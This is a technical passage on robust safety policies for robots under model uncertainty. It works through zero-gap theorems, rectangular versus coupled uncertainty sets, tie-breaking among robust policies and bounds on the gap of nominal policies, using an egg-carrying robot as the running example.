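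The repair is simple, and since the training procedure uses a discount anyway, it is probably what Seo and Bajcsy had in mind. A clean statement uses the same γ throughout:

*Let F be rectangular, and let W_max be the unique solution of the discounted equation W = T_max W. If a policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest worst-case expectation of W_max, then its gap is zero from every state.*

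This assumes, as above, that the minimum and maximum exist. The proof given earlier in this section is already a proof of this version.

### What coverage adds

A robust policy has zero gap with respect to the uncertainty set F even if F is badly wrong, because both terms of the gap are worst cases over F and neither depends on the dynamics the robot actually meets. When they introduce their results, Seo and Bajcsy assume that F contains those dynamics, but the zero-gap theorem doesn't need this assumption.

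If the actual dynamics lie in F, the robot's true safety value is at least J(π_rob, z), the best guarantee any policy could achieve. Otherwise, it can be lower. For example, at a radius of 0.154, the slow tilt has a guaranteed value of 0.5 and zero gap. If the spatula is so sticky that a slow tilt always flips the egg, an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model, the true value is −1, but the gap is still zero.

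The theorem also assumes that the state is complete. If the numbers computed from the camera images leave out something relevant, the theorem still holds for the world model but may not hold for the robot.

### Trained policies only approximate the solution

No one can solve the robust equation exactly when the state has a thousand numbers. Seo and Bajcsy instead train three neural networks: one estimates the robust value of each action, one acts as the adversary, and one is the policy. They note that the guarantees hold only to the extent that the adversary stays within the uncertainty set and the optimization succeeds.

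Small errors in the value can greatly weaken the guarantee. Grand-Clément shows for cumulative reward that if an estimate is within δ of the optimal robust value in every state, a policy that picks the best action according to that estimate has a gap of at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). The proof again uses only the contraction property, so the bound also applies to safety values. The bound is 18δ for γ = 0.9 and 198δ for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 permits a gap of 1.98, when the largest possible gap is 2. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the estimate would have to be within about 0.0005 of the optimal value in every state. Actual gaps may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to guarantee this.

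Even this calculation assumes that the policy evaluates each action against the true worst distribution. The egg robot's adversary can only shift the mean and covariance of the world model's Gaussian prediction. That is enough when the value is a linear function of the next state, because reweighting a Gaussian by exp(−V/λ) gives another Gaussian with a different mean, but it is not enough near a sharp drop in value. Suppose the fast tilt moves the egg by a Gaussian amount, and the egg flips if it moves past a threshold, which happens 10% of the time under the nominal model. At a radius of 0.14, the worst distribution raises the chance of a flip to about 29%, but the worst Gaussian raises it only to about 24.5%. A robot trained against the Gaussian adversary would estimate the fast tilt's worst case as 0.51 and prefer it to the slow tilt's 0.5. The fast tilt's true worst case is 0.42, so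 the trained policy has a gap of 0.08.

The opposite error can also occur, because only a penalty keeps the adversary inside the uncertainty set. At a radius of 0.044, the fast tilt guarantees 0.6. If the penalty is too weak and the adversary leaves the set by raising the chance of a flip to 30%, the fast tilt appears to guarantee only 0.4. The robot then tilts slowly and again has a gap, this time of 0.1.

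*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* raises a broader objection to trained adversaries. In practice they try a limited number of models, and the worst distribution may lie between them. Its method instead trains a network to predict the single number λ in the KL formula (more precisely, its inverse). Since the formula takes a maximum over λ, a wrong prediction makes the estimate too low, never too high, apart from sampling error, and a small error changes the estimate only in proportion to the square of the error. This method seems preferable where it applies, but the formula doesn't cover the egg robot's limit on unfamiliar states.

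The value network has a subtler problem. Its training procedure takes the minimum with the present margin for each sampled next state and then averages, whereas the theorem's equation averages first. Suppose the present margin is 0.2. One action's worst-case outcomes are a value of 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and another action always leads to a value of 0.1. By the theorem's equation, leaving out the discount, the first action is worth min{0.2, 0.4} = 0.2 and the second 0.1. By the training rule, the first is worth 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.16 and the second is still worth 0.1. A perfectly trained policy would therefore take the second action and have a gap of about 0.1. It is hard to call that a fault in the policy, since the second action never leads to failure and the first does 30% of the time. The zero-gap proof would also work for values defined by the training rule,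 but Seo and Bajcsy don't use those values to define the gap.

Finally, the policy and the adversary have to reach the saddle point while each adjusts to the other. Seo and Bajcsy update the adversary faster than the policy to help them converge, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees they will reach a global saddle point. The policy's training objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which helps it explore but moves it away from the best action. Theorem 2 therefore gives training a target, and how close a particular policy comes to it has to be measured.

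## When the same unknown acts in many states

The zero-gap theorem assumes a rectangular set, and a single unknown friction doesn't produce one. A spatula that is slippery when the robot lifts the egg is still slippery when the robot serves it. But a rectangular adversary picks the dynamics separately at each state and action, so it can make the spatula slippery for lifting and sticky for serving.

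A task with two stages, carrying and serving, shows what this extra freedom can cost. The margin is 1 while the egg is safe and −1 forever after a failure. Carrying quickly fails 20% of the time on a slippery spatula and never on a sticky one. Serving quickly fails 20% of the time on a sticky spatula and never on a slippery one. The robot can also do either stage carefully, which fails 15% of the time whatever the friction. Ignoring the discount, the safety values are:

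| Carrying, serving | Slippery | Sticky | Worst case, fixed friction | Worst case, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, quick | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Quick, careful | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Careful, quick | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Careful, careful | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |

With a fixed friction, the robot should be quick at both stages. The rectangular set also includes a spatula whose friction changes between the stages. This lowers the chance of success when the robot is quick at both from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the robust policy is careful at both. That policy has zero gap in the rectangular set, but a gap of 0.155 if F contains only the two frictions that can occur.

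The difference arises because the worst friction is not the same at each stage. If a slippery spatula were worse at both stages, the adversary would choose it both times and the rectangular calculation would be exact.

Coupling of this kind is common. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states that when transition probabilities depend on parameters and one parameter affects two different state–action pairs, the uncertainty set is in general not rectangular. Estimating a model from data can also introduce coupling, even without a shared physical cause. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of a confidence region around the estimated model. Such a region limits the total misfit, so one transition probability can be far from its estimate only if the others are close to theirs.

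### Independence by state, or by state and action

The kind of rectangular set used so far, which Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) studied, is usually called sa-rectangular:

F = product over all z and a of F(z, a).

Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) developed the theory of a looser form, called s-rectangular, in which the adversary chooses separately only for every state:

F = product over all z of F(z).

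Here each element of F(z) specifies the dynamics for all the actions in state z together, so the set can link a fast tilt to a slow tilt from the same position. For example, Ho and colleagues give the adversary a budget in each state for deviating from the nominal model, and it must divide that budget among the actions. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the looser s-rectangular form to Epstein and Schneider (2003).

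A fixed friction generally fits neither form, since it links the dynamics in different states.

### The fork, worked through

Grand-Clément's example of the machine at the fork, with cumulative reward, shows how much depends on what the adversary may choose. The reward is on the left in one model and on the right in the other. If the model were known, the machine would collect the reward every second step, for a total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74 with γ = 0.9.

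A stationary policy, one that uses only the current state, goes left with a fixed probability x. It collects 4.74x under one model and 4.74(1 − x) under the other. The lower of the two is highest at x = 0.5, where both equal 2.37.

The policy that tosses a coin only at the first visit earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 there on average and then collects every later reward, worth γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 0.729/0.19 ≈ 3.84. Its expected total is 4.29 under either model. No policy can guarantee more, because the first choice must be made without knowing which model is true, so it earns half the first reward on average over the two models.

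The two models differ only at the fork, so this set is s-rectangular. Memory helps because the adversary must commit to one of the two models, and the policy can identify which one from a single observation. The table shows what three policies guarantee as the adversary's options change.

| What the adversary picks | Always left | Coin at every visit | Coin once, then learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two models, for good | 0 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
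| Either model or a mixture of them, for good | 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| One of the two models, again at every visit | 0 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| The outcome of each action, separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing mixtures removes the advantage of memory. In an even mixture, each direction is rewarded half the time, so there is nothing useful to learn and every policy earns 2.37. This agrees with a theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues that some stationary policy is always best when a compact s-rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its models. If the adversary can choose again at every visit, learning is harmful, because the adversary can reverse the directions as soon as the machine acts on what it has observed.

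In the last row, the set is sa-rectangular and contains a model in which neither direction gives any reward. Every policy therefore guarantees 0 and has zero gap, including the one that always goes left. The criterion no longer distinguishes a policy that loses at most 0.45 under either of the original models from one that may never earn any reward.

### When the first mistake is final

A wrong turn at the fork loses the machine one reward, and it can use the information afterwards. A wrong turn can lower a safety value more. Suppose that it leads to a permanent failure with margin −1, and that the margin is otherwise 1. Ignoring the discount, a policy that always goes left has a worst case of −1, and so does one that tosses a coin at every visit, because it will eventually choose wrongly. Tossing once and repeating whatever worked gives a value of 0, since the machine fails on its first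 choice half the time and otherwise never fails. Memory still helps, but not knowing the right turn now lowers the value by half the distance between certain safety and certain failure, whereas with rewards it lowered the total by less than a tenth.

To do better, the robot has to learn about the unknown before it risks failure. Suppose it must serve the egg, and that a fast tilt flips the egg on a slippery spatula while a slow tilt flips it on a sticky one. Tossing a coin to choose the tilt guarantees a margin of only 0, because the coin may pick the wrong one. If the robot can first tip the spatula slightly, the egg will slide a little on a slippery surface and stay put on a sticky one. If this test lowers the margin to 0.8 at worst, and the right tilt lowers it no further, testing first guarantees a margin of 0.8.

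With a rectangular set that allows the same range of frictions in every state, the adversary can choose a sticky spatula for the slow tilt even after the egg slides during the test. Every policy then has a worst case of −1, so by this criterion running the test is no better than skipping it.

One remedy is to include what the robot has learned in the state. If the egg robot's state, a string of numbers, records that the egg slid, the world model can use that record to predict the result of the next tilt. An uncertainty set centred on that prediction may then exclude the sticky spatula, and it can still be rectangular. This works only as far as the learned state retains the evidence, and the adversary can still change the friction from state to state within the remaining range.

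### Memory, starting points and hardness

The fork shows that optimal policies may need memory when the set is not both convex and rectangular. If a small loss is acceptable, they need it only for a limited time. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the rewards after the first 66 steps total less than 0.01 after discounting, so the policy can ignore its history from then on. For safety values between −1 and 1, 51 steps are enough.

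A shared unknown can also make the best policy depend on how the starting state is drawn. In Grand-Clément's example, an unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects two states, and only the first reward counts. In state A, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In state B, the machine can refuse a gamble and earn nothing, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average. Starting from B, it should refuse, because the gamble loses 1 if p is 0, which it may be.

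Now let a fair coin decide whether the machine starts in A or B. If it always refuses the gamble, it earns (1 − p)/2 on average, which falls to 0 when p is 1. If it accepts half the time, it earns

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The gamble pays best when state A pays nothing, so it acts as insurance. The policy that is best from B is therefore not best from the random start, and remembering the past can't reconcile the two, since only the first action matters. With a separate p for each state, the insurance fails and the machine should refuse again.

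If policies may use their history, some policy is always best from every fixed starting state. It remembers where it began and follows the best policy for that state, so it may act differently in the same later state depending on where it started. With finitely many states and actions, this construction also works for discounted safety values, so zero gap from every starting state remains possible even when the set isn't rectangular. Requiring the same policy to be best for every random start as well is much stricter. Grand-Clément proves that among compact convex sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee such a policy for all rewards and discount factors.

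Finding the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, as in the round-trip problem. A second proof, which Grand-Clément found with OpenAI's ChatGPT, needs only one shared unknown. A walker jumps around a network, and the same unknown distribution determines its next place wherever it stands. It earns 1 whenever it stays put or jumps between two places that have no link. The adversary therefore wants to confine the walker to a group of places that are all linked to each other, and the bigger the group, the less often the walker stays put. With a discount of ½, the worst-case return is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest such group, and finding k is a standard NP-hard problem.

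### Why the robust Bellman equation needs a rectangular set

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in every state. Its solution is the policy's true worst case if a single model in F attains all those minima at once. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this requirement simultaneous solvability. They prove that the two rectangular forms are the only ones that satisfy it for every choice of rewards. (Strictly, the condition applies to the set after adding all mixtures of its models.)

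Suppose F is convex but not rectangular. Then combining one state's dynamics from one model in F with another state's dynamics from a different model can give a model g outside F. Since F is convex, a flat surface separates it from g, so some weighting of the transition probabilities gives g a lower total than any model in F. If those weights are the rewards, minimizing state by state produces a total at least as low as g's. No model in F can reach a total that low, so the equation is too pessimistic.

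The rewards in this argument depend on the next state as well as the present one. Safety margins depend only on the present state, so for them a weaker condition is enough: for any assignment of values to states, one model in F must be worst everywhere. Some coupled sets meet it. Goyal and Grand-Clement study sets of the form

f(z′ | z, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z, a) wᵢ(z′),

in which every transition distribution is a known blend of a few unknown distributions wᵢ, and the adversary chooses each wᵢ independently. Because the weights uᵢ are never negative, the worst wᵢ is simply the one with the lowest expected next value, no matter which state or action uses it. Sharing doesn't constrain the adversary at all.

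Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that where the Bellman equation works for a coupled set, the smallest rectangular set containing it gives every stationary policy the same worst case, so the coupling doesn't affect the assessment. Goyal and Grand-Clement had earlier found in two numerical examples that their robust policy did better than one computed for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal model. If the later result is right, that improvement came from a better choice of plausible distributions at each state and action, not from the coupling.

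Friction in the two-stage egg task doesn't fit this pattern. A slippery spatula is worse for quick carrying but better for quick serving, so no single friction value is worst in every state, and the rectangular value, 0.28, is well below the true value of 0.6.

### Fixed and changing adversaries

Rectangularity is easier to justify when the unknown can change at every step, as a gust of wind can, than when it is fixed, like the mass of an egg. Grand-Clément makes this connection exact for cumulative reward, using an adversary that chooses a model at every step from any compact set F, rectangular or not. If the adversary sees both the state and the action before choosing, each stationary policy has the same worst case as it would against a fixed model from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing F. If the adversary sees only the state before choosing, the same holds for the smallest s-rectangular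 set containing F. A designer who adopts a rectangular set is therefore assuming, in effect, that the unknown can change at every step in response to what the robot is doing.

If the adversary must choose before seeing the current state, the set keeps some of its coupling between states, and a changing unknown can be far worse than a fixed one. For example, suppose a system has two states and earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it stays where it is. One model sends the system to the first state from anywhere, another sends it to the second, and F contains both models and all their mixtures. With γ = 0.9, every fixed model in F gives a return of at least 4.99. An adversary that alternates between the two models can make the system move at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

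An intermediate model, known as "lightning does not strike twice", lets the dynamics depart from the nominal ones at most k times. This might suit rare gusts but would not suit friction. The model also assumes that the number of past departures is available to the policy. Grand-Clément questions how a robot that observes only states could distinguish a departure from an unlucky draw.

### The case for rectangular sets

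Researchers keep using rectangular sets largely because they can solve the resulting planning problems. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms for common s-rectangular sets are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

There is also a good safety argument for using a rectangular set R that contains the true uncertainty set F. Because R contains F, J_R(π, z) ≤ J_F(π, z) for every policy and state. If a designer computes a worst case of 0.445 over R and the actual friction lies in F, the designer can rely on 0.445 as a lower bound. Any error is on the side of caution, as most people would want in a safety filter.

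The lower bound does not extend to the gap, because the best achievable value over F is also higher. But it does limit the damage. If π_R is the robust policy for R, then

G_F(π_R, z) ≤ max over π of J_F(π, z) − J_R(π_R, z).

In the two-stage task this is 0.6 − 0.445 = 0.155, which equals the careful policy's gap. The best value over F may be hard to compute, but it can't exceed the best value under any one model in F, and finding that is an ordinary planning problem. For a slippery spatula the best value is 0.7, so a designer could certify a gap of at most 0.7 − 0.445 = 0.255 without solving the coupled problem. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for continuous-time systems, where a set that isn't rectangular has a weaker performance guarantee that depends on its distance to the closest rectangular set.

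I would be wrong to treat caution as free, however.

A rectangular set can make the robot give up performance to protect against a spatula that cannot exist. At the fork, it left the designer with no basis for choosing a policy.

### Planning against an unknown that stays fixed

Recent work tries to keep the coupling between states. Wang and Si describe several algorithms that don't use the robust Bellman equation. Li and colleagues use gradients to improve a policy and can find its true worst case, but their method takes significant computation. Kumar and colleagues found a family of coupled uncertainty sets for which a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time.

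Wang and Si study the long-run average reward against an adversary that chooses one model and never changes it. They prove that a policy is robustly optimal if its total regret grows more slowly than time under every model in the set. The best guarantee then equals the optimal average reward under the least favorable model. Not knowing the model doesn't lower this guarantee, because the reward lost while learning becomes negligible when averaged over infinitely many steps.

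Those early losses can be arbitrarily large, so Wang and Si also construct a policy that limits them. It runs in stages, following the best policy for a candidate worst model while statistically testing whether the observed transitions fit that model. If they don't fit, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Later stages are longer, and false alarms become rarer. The policy's expected total reward never falls more than a constant below what the robust average would give, however long it runs.

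Whether such learning policies exist depends on a condition called weak communication, which roughly means that no action can permanently cut the system off from states it may need later. Wang and Si give an example without this condition in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. A flipped egg violates the condition because no later action can restore it. In the version of the fork with a final failure, an informed policy has a safety value of 1 under both models, but the best guarantee without that information is 0, and later learning cannot reduce the difference.

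## What zero gap does not establish

A policy has zero gap from a state if no other policy has a better worst case from that state, even if that worst case is bad. Suppose the margin is 1 if the robot saves the egg and −1 if it drops it, and the egg hangs halfway over the edge of the spatula. Under the worst plausible dynamics, even the best policy saves the egg only 35% of the time. Ignoring the discount, that policy has a worst-case value of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3 and a gap of zero. Now suppose the egg is in the middle of the spatula, where the best policy has a worst-case value of 0.9 and the robot's policy has one of 0.8. The robot's gap is larger, at 0.1, but it drops the egg at most 10% of the time, compared with up to 65% in the first case.

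With graded margins and deterministic dynamics, a best worst-case value of −0.3 means that every policy is certain to fail under at least one plausible model. Seo and Bajcsy use the term "robust unsafe set" for the states where the best worst-case value is zero or less. Their zero-gap theorem applies in every state, including these. Their filter gives control to the robust policy in these states because no action has a positive value.

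A policy's gap can close because the alternatives get worse. At a KL radius of 0.154, the fast tilt had a worst-case value of 0.4 and the slow tilt had 0.5, so the fast tilt's gap was 0.1. If a fault in the wrist joint rules out slow tilts, the fast tilt becomes the best remaining option and its gap falls to zero. The egg is no safer, because the fast tilt's worst-case value is still 0.4.

A designer should report the worst-case value J beside the gap. If J is low and the gap is large, the designer should look for a better policy. If J is low and the gap is zero, no policy can help, and the designer has to change something else, for example by adding a sensor that narrows the uncertainty set or making the filter intervene earlier.

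### Ties between policies with zero gap

Suppose the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model and one adverse model, and the robot has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Value, nominal model | Value, adverse model | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A is the nominal policy. B and C both have zero gap, but there is no reason to choose C, since B does equally well under the adverse model and better under the nominal one. B therefore dominates C. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy dominates it, as with A, B and D.

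*Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) applies this idea to robust linear optimization, where the standard method optimizes only the worst case. The paper shows that this method can return a solution like C, and it proposes methods for finding one like B, which it calls Pareto robustly optimal. These methods involve solving problems of the same complexity as the original one. *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond linear programs.

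Only another zero-gap policy can dominate a zero-gap policy, because the dominating policy's worst case must be at least as good. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that some zero-gap policy is Pareto efficient if there are finitely many models and the set of achievable returns is compact. The zero-gap policy with the highest total return over all the models is efficient, because any policy that dominated it would also have zero gap and would have a higher total. In the table, B's total is 0.7 and C's is 0.4.

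A simpler rule is to break ties by nominal value, which also selects B. In a linear problem, this rule always gives an efficient choice if the nominal model lies strictly inside a convex uncertainty set, because an advantage of one option over another that is linear in the model, never negative, and zero at an interior point must be zero everywhere. Safety values aren't linear in the dynamics, so the rule can select a dominated policy. Suppose a policy E matches B under both models in the table, but under a third model E has a value of 0.6 and B has 0.3. Both have zero gap and the same nominal value, but E dominates B.

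*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies such ties for cumulative reward and s-rectangular sets. Its algorithm first finds the actions that are optimal in the worst case, then keeps those with the highest return under the most favorable dynamics. If only one policy is left, no other policy dominates it. If several are left, the algorithm compares how quickly their returns change as the dynamics move between the worst and best cases. For a safety policy, the nominal value seems a better first tie-breaker, since the best case may be as unlikely as the worst. Any ties that remain still need a further check, like the comparison of how quickly returns change.

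Ordinary software does not make this check. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a popular program for analyzing decision models, on a robot that crosses a slippery grid in as few steps as possible. For each move, the robot can choose an option with a fixed chance of slipping or one with an unknown chance that is no higher. The two options have the same worst case, but the second may be better. PRISM chose the second option in about 22% of the states when the input file listed it after the other, and in 85% to 90% when the file listed it first. Adding the best-case step gave the better option in every state and less than doubled the running time.

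When decisions are made in stages, a worst-case comparison can fail to reveal that one choice is dominated. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of radiotherapy in two sessions. The tumour needs a total dose between 50 and 60, and the doctors learn the exact requirement only after the first session. Each session must deliver between 20 and 40, and a lower total is better for the healthy tissue. The worst-case total is 60 whether the first dose is 25 or 35.

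If the tumour needs only 50, doctors who gave a first dose of 25 can stop at a total of 50, but a first dose of 35 forces a total of 55 because the second session can't deliver less than 20. The larger first dose is never better and sometimes worse. A planner who fixes both doses in advance would not notice this, because every fixed plan that is optimal in the worst case delivers 60 whatever the tumour needs. A robot's first action can likewise rule out options that would have been useful only under mild dynamics.

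### The price under the nominal model

B is 0.4 worse than A if the nominal model is right, and one can object that this is too much to lose for protection against a model that may never apply. Abate and colleagues make a similar point about a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. On average, B beats A only if the adverse model is more than 40% likely, and a designer may include a model in the uncertainty set because it is possible, even if they think it is much less likely than that.

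The main reply is that failures may be irreversible. A robot can't make up for a broken egg by carrying the next one with more clearance. The strength of this reply depends on what the margins measure. If they measure clearance and the dynamics are deterministic, A fails under the adverse model, while B succeeds under both and gives up only spare clearance under the nominal one. Most people would accept that loss. But if the margin is 1 for success and −1 for failure, the values translate into probabilities of failure. A fails 5% of the time under the nominal model and 70% under the adverse one, compared with 25% and 40% for B. Choosing B then means five times as many irreversible failures if the nominal model is right.

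Irreversibility can be a good reason to reject A, but it does not require zero gap, since D also has a positive value under both models. D guarantees 0.1 less than B but gains 0.3 more under the nominal model, and it has the smallest maximum regret of the four. D seems the most sensible choice unless the adverse model is quite likely or the last 0.1 of guaranteed safety is especially valuable.

A designer can allow for such a choice by setting a minimum worst-case value and maximizing the nominal value among the policies that meet it. This rule selects D if the minimum is 0 and B if it is 0.15. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, propose a rule of this kind for a company that already has a working policy. They maximize performance in a simulator while requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the old one in reality. Since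 the true dynamics are unknown, they enforce this requirement for the worst case over an uncertainty set.

Robustness sometimes worsens nominal performance very little. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust and nominal controllers on ten randomly generated linear systems with uncertain noise. As the uncertainty set grew, the robust controller had a much lower worst-case cost than the nominal one, but its cost under the nominal noise was not substantially higher. These systems had only two state variables and ran for two steps, so the result may not extend to longer tasks.

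*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) finds a clearer tradeoff in a placement problem. At the largest radius reported, the worst-case score rose 18.3%, from 0.261 to 0.309, while placement quality fell 10.7%. At half that radius, the worst-case score was 0.271 and placement quality fell 2.1%. By these figures, the middle setting captures only about a fifth of the gain in robustness, although the study describes it as capturing most of the gain. Neither study uses safety values, and the two results together suggest that a designer has to measure how much performance is lost by adding robustness for the task at hand.

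### Zero gap at the start and in later states

A policy can have zero gap at the start of a task and a large gap in a state it reaches later. Suppose the egg starts near the edge of the spatula, with a margin of 0.1, and the robot's first move brings it to the middle, where the margin is 1. From there, a careful policy guarantees 0.9 and a careless one only 0.1. The starting margin limits both policies to a value of 0.1 under every plausible model, so both have zero gap at the start, but the careless policy has a gap of 0.8 once the egg is in the middle. Comparing their values at the start can't distinguish the two policies, even with a test for dominance. With cumulative rewards, by contrast, a poor choice in a state that the policy is sure to reach would lower the total measured from the start.

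A policy may also act badly in states it never visits from a given starting point. Grand-Clément compares this with game theory, where players in an equilibrium may have bad plans for positions that never arise. A stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires good play in every position, and a policy that is optimal from every state meets a similar standard. The search for a worst model has the same problem, because the worst dynamics for one starting state can be harmless in states the policy doesn't reach from there. Testing the policy from those states under the same dynamics may therefore miss a failure.

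This matters for a safety filter because the robot's ordinary policy determines the state in which the safety policy takes over. The egg may already be sliding, with the spatula at an angle the safety policy would never have chosen. Zero gap from the original starting state does not guarantee zero gap from there. The safety policy needs zero gap in every state where it might take over, and since the designer may not know in advance what the ordinary policy will do, that means every state the robot could reach.

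The exact robust policy meets this requirement because Seo and Bajcsy's theorem holds for every state, but a trained policy may not. Seo and Bajcsy's trained policy learns from recorded states and from the states it reaches in imagined runs that start from them. If the robot's ordinary policy behaves differently from the behaviour in the recordings, it may hand over control in a state that the safety policy rarely encountered in training.

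Computing a new policy at takeover would avoid relying on the old one. Bertsimas and colleagues note that a planner can often solve the later stage again once the unknown becomes known, if there is enough time. The egg robot, however, takes fifteen actions a second, which leaves under 70 milliseconds for each decision.

Gaps can't be negative, so if the average gap over finitely many starting states is exactly zero and every state has positive weight, the gap is zero in all of them. A small positive average doesn't rule out a large gap in a few states. If one of a hundred equally weighted states has a gap of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01, even if the filter usually takes over in that state.

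## How large the gap of a nominal policy can be

Computing a nominal policy takes only ordinary planning, with no adversary to train, so a designer may want to know how much it could lose in the worst case. In their Corollary 2, Seo and Bajcsy give a limit that depends only on the KL radius ε and the discount factor γ:

0 ≤ G(π_nom, z) ≤ 2 min(1, κ), with κ = √2 · γ√ε / (1 − γ).

Here π_nom is the nominal policy. The bound never exceeds 2 because safety values lie between −1 and 1.

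### From one step to a whole task

The proof first bounds how much a change in the dynamics affects one step, then a whole task, and finally the comparison between two policies.

1. Within a KL radius of ε, the total variation distance is at most √(ε/2), a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Since values differ by at most 2, the expected next value changes by at most 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε).
2. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states, between a policy's values under the nominal model and under another model in the uncertainty set F. The expected next values can differ because the values themselves differ, by at most Δ, and because the probabilities differ, which adds at most √(2ε). Taking the minimum with the same margin can't widen the difference, and the discount multiplies it by γ. Hence Δ ≤ γ(Δ + √(2ε)), which gives Δ ≤ γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ) = κ.
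3. Every policy's worst-case value is therefore within κ of its nominal value. The robust policy's worst case is at most κ above its nominal value, and the nominal policy's is at most κ below. Since the nominal policy has the higher nominal value, or an equal one, its gap is at most 2κ.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, one step can shift the expected value by about 0.045. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so κ is about 0.40 and the bound on the gap is about 0.80. The bound reaches 2 when ε is about 0.006, and beyond that it is uninformative because every policy's gap is at most 2. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 99 and the bound reaches 2 when ε is about 0.00005.

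The corollary also states that the gap is positive whenever the nominal policy's worst-case value is below the robust policy's. That only restates the definition of the gap, so showing that nominal policies can have positive gaps requires an example, such as the fast tilt.

### Tightening the bound

If F contains the nominal model, the bound on the gap falls from 2κ to κ. The robust policy's worst case is then at most its own nominal value, which is at most the nominal policy's nominal value. The nominal policy's worst case is at most κ below its nominal value, so it is also at most κ below the robust policy's worst case. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

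Seo and Bajcsy assume in Corollary 1 that F contains the nominal model, but their limit on unfamiliar states could exclude that model. If the world model itself assigns such states too much probability, only the 2κ bound still holds.

The same inequalities limit how much value switching to the robust policy can lose if the nominal model is right. When F contains the nominal model, the robust policy's nominal value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the nominal policy's worst-case value. The loss is therefore at most κ.

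Comparing whole paths gives a larger improvement. The derivation of κ allows the adversary to shift the expected value by the full √(2ε) at every step, even when the robot has probably dropped the egg already and little expected value remains to be lost. The following argument takes this into account.

1. Read the discounted equation as a stopping game. In each state, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ and the score is the present margin. Otherwise an imagined opponent, who wants a low score, either stops there with the same score or lets the robot take another step. The opponent's choice produces the minimum in the equation.
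2. Fix the opponent's rule for stopping. Each path then has one score between −1 and 1, and the expected number of steps is at most γ/(1 − γ).
3. KL divergence adds up along a path. If each step contributes at most ε, the divergence between the two distributions over whole paths is at most εγ/(1 − γ).
4. Pinsker's inequality, applied once to whole paths, limits the change in the expected score to √(2εγ/(1 − γ)). This holds for every stopping rule, so it also holds for the lowest expected score over all rules, which is the safety value.

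The path bound is smaller than κ by a factor of √(γ/(1 − γ)), which is 3 for γ = 0.9 and almost 10 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, it limits the gap to about 0.13 if F contains the nominal model. With γ = 0.99, the bound stays below 2 up to a radius of about 0.02.

### A small risk at every step

Suppose the robot has to carry an egg for a long time, starting with a margin of 1. A loose grip keeps the margin at 1 until the egg falls, which has a 0.1% chance of happening at each step under the nominal model. After a fall, the margin is −1 forever. With a tight grip the egg never falls, but the pressure on the shell lowers the margin to 0.7 from the next step on. With γ = 0.99, the nominal values are 0.82 for the loose grip and 0.70 for the tight one, so the nominal policy uses the loose grip.

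| KL radius ε | Highest chance of a drop per step | Worst case, loose grip | Worst case, tight grip | Gap, loose grip | Path bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | −0.58 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2 |

A radius of 0.001 raises the chance of a drop before the episode ends from about 9% to 21%, because the robot takes the risk repeatedly. The same radius would hardly matter if the robot took the risk only once. Corollary 2 gives a bound of 2 in every row but the first. At a radius of 0.001, the path bound is more than three times the actual gap, but it does rule out a gap of 1.

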